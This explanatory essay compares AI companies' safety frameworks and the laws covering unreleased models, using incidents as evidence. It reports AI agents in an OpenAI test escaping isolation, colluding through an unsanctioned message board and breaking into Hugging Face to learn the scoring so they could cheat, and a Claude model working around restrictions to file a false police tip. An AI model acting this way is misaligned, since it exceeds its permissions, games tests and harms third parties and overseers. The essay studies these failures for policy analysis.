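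The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. One concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and another concerns new ones. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, such as training their successors. The fourth concerns AI that automates research.

A model crosses Anthropic's research threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. For example, if developers normally triple both their compute and how efficiently they use it each year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In a securities filing of 10 November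 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has similar "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, the company added a level for harmful manipulation. It also extended its safety reviews, which had focused on external launches, to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research.

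### What the revisions changed

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first, it promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Some early revisions loosened particular duties. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its latest round under the old rule was three days late, and says the longer interval would avoid rushed tests. The change may well produce better tests, but it also gives a model longer to improve before anyone checks it. In May 2025, it narrowed the range of attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now excluded all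 sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at that security level came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. The previous policy had committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. In the new one, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

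Anthropic argues that risk depends on the whole industry. In its view, if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. But any leading developer could use this argument to justify continuing, including one that its rivals consider careless.

In return, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already reported on. These include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An outside expert must review the report if it covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important evidence. Anthropic had also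 promised to share the complete report with all staff who have regular security clearance, but in July it changed this to at least 200 employees.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision also went in both directions. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" one with appropriate safeguards. This is partly because the levels now describe what a model can do, and OpenAI separately judges how much risk remains after safeguards.

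OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics. But it gave more attention to models that misbehave during internal use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this much better than the old version, but finds the safeguards too vague to be much of a commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* mainly objects that the framework covers only specific dangers the company can name and measure, which in practice exempts any danger that nobody yet knows how to test for.

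New laws have partly reversed the removal of persuasion from the risks covered. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, includes harmful manipulation among its risks. Anthropic also complies with laws such as SB 53 through documents separate from its voluntary policy. This separation may make it harder for a state to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

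### Promises that depend on rivals

Under Anthropic's current policy, the company's firmest promises to delay a model depend on what its competitors are doing and apply only to models past the research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly in the lead | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed until it can |
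| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

The policy does not list the last situation, but the conditions on the others imply it. Commercial pressure would also be greatest in that situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its commitments do not cover, which leaves the decision open.

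OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Even with that last condition, the weaker the other developer's safeguards are, the further OpenAI may relax its own. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections.

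American Airlines made a similar argument when it cited Continental's low costs as a reason to keep its lower pay scale. A promise tied to rivals' actions can also improve safety, as in the third row of the table, but only if companies can see those actions. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report that normally describes a model's safety tests. The company told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's revised framework, published the same week, covers every frontier model it plans to release, as well as updates that prove unexpectedly capable. The company's internal safety group decides doubtful cases.

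The omission may have done little harm, because OpenAI released a stronger model, o3, with a system card that same week. But "frontier" is a relative term. GPT-4.1 was better at programming than GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model a year earlier. If the frontier keeps advancing, a company can release increasingly capable models without a full report, as long as it has a stronger model. SB 53 now limits this discretion for the largest models, because its duty to publish information depends on training compute, not on how the company describes the model.

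### What the law says about unreleased models

Companies usually use a model in-house before they sell it, so they may be the first to encounter its faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

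SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of these risks, normally every three months. But it has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others. State officials may therefore learn about the risks of an internal model that the public does not know exists.

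The EU AI Act is less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* takes the narrower view that the duties to report serious incidents and secure a model begin when a company places the model on the market. The main model in the July break-in never reached the market. In the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that unreleased models may still fall under the Act. She thinks the question is especially important because AI companies already use their models heavily in AI research, which could lead to systems that build their own successors.

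The Act's text gives some support to both views. Its exemption for research and testing before release supports the narrower one. But a recital treats a company's own model as being on the market once the company builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. Putting a system into service can include use by the company's own staff, as with the bank's hiring tool. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

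On this reading, a model used only in tests is probably exempt, but a model that writes much of the code for a commercial product is harder to describe as inessential. If courts adopt the narrower view, a company could use its strongest model for research for months before the EU's safety duties applied to that model. Few companies would withhold a model permanently to avoid those duties, because they would lose the revenue from selling it.

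### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The AI agents in these tests escaped their isolated environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

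The commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. Most of the rest came from an internal research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as similar in scale to Sol and says the company never intended to release it.

OpenAI had safeguards that might have prevented the attack, but it did not use them in these tests. It already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses with its public chatbot could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems. OpenAI made these estimates with hindsight, and METR and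 Redwood did not assess its safeguards.

Wider monitoring alone might not have been enough. An OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. After another alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

Companies have a good reason to remove some safeguards during testing. If a model refuses to attempt a cyberattack, testers can't tell whether it could carry one out. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for tests on versions that almost never refuse. But this only justifies removing the refusals, because a company can still monitor and isolate a model that doesn't refuse.

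It is unclear whether OpenAI's framework required more protection. The framework covers important internal agents if they substantially advance what AI can do, but this model was similar in scale to one OpenAI already had. It also requires safeguards against misbehaviour when OpenAI deploys a model with High cyber abilities internally on a large scale. A test with more than a thousand agents was large, but OpenAI might not have classed it as a deployment.

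SB 53's reporting duty may not have applied either, as the previous section explained. Even if EU law does not cover the internal model, the break-in might count as a reportable incident there because Sol played a part in it, provided Sol was on the European market at the time.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, has a similar gap. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, developers would have to report only certain events, and only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill cites the break-in as an example of the danger, but the break-in began inside a structured test.

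### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI extended its safeguards quickly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models. It also requires stronger isolation whenever its systems run model-written code.

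The framework itself changed more slowly. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was still rewriting the framework and already had evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and described the safeguards the company considered sufficient. In simulated tests based on the July incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra broadly two days after confirming the rating but limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

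Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. These changes raise protection for unreleased models, but OpenAI can still revise most of them by itself.

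### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The incidents involved weaker models as well as strong ones. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. But the tip took two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October 2026.

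Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic had released a year earlier, with lighter safeguards than its larger models had. Unlike the model behind the Hugging Face attack, it was publicly available, so Anthropic's risk reports were supposed to cover it. But those reports deal with catastrophic risks, and a false tip is nowhere near catastrophic. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes it for the same reason. The incident therefore fell outside the frameworks because it did so little harm, not because of the model's release status.

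Afterwards, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This restriction applies to every model, whereas OpenAI's monitoring requirement covers only models at least as capable as Sol, which almost certainly excludes one as weak as Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic can no longer test how its models behave on real websites, so it may eventually want to restore some access.

Uuk reports that the European Commission also asked the two companies about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If those claims are correct, limits on what a model can access will become more important, because they do not depend on anyone noticing its misbehaviour.

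### The case for focusing on the strongest models

Companies defend these limits by arguing that safety staff and computing power are scarce. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic also recommends that industry-wide rules spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

Monitoring every model can take a lot of computation. Suppose the strongest models account for a third of the computation a company uses to run its models, and monitoring adds 20 percent to the computation of each model it covers. Monitoring only the strongest models then adds about 7 percent to the total, while monitoring every model adds 20 percent. The two incidents also fit the argument. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, while Haiku 4.5 sent a message that went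 to spam.

But a company that concentrates its effort has to judge correctly where the danger is. Before July, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs because it considered them the riskiest work. The attack came from an evaluation. Because the model involved was among OpenAI's most capable, the attack is a stronger argument against exempting some uses of powerful models than against giving those models priority.

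The Haiku case better supports applying some safeguards, but not all, to every model. Restricting internet access takes far less computation than continuous monitoring, so a company can restrict access widely and reserve measures that need more computation for its strongest models. Minor incidents can also expose weaknesses that matter more in more capable models. If Anthropic took two months to discover and report a false police tip, it might also have been slow to notice a more capable model doing something similar.

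Ranking models by ability can also underestimate the risk from many agents working together. OpenAI found that the agents in July shared discoveries and computing power across separate tests, and could do far more together than any one could alone. A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore decide that a model is too weak to need the strictest safeguards, even if a thousand copies working together would need them.
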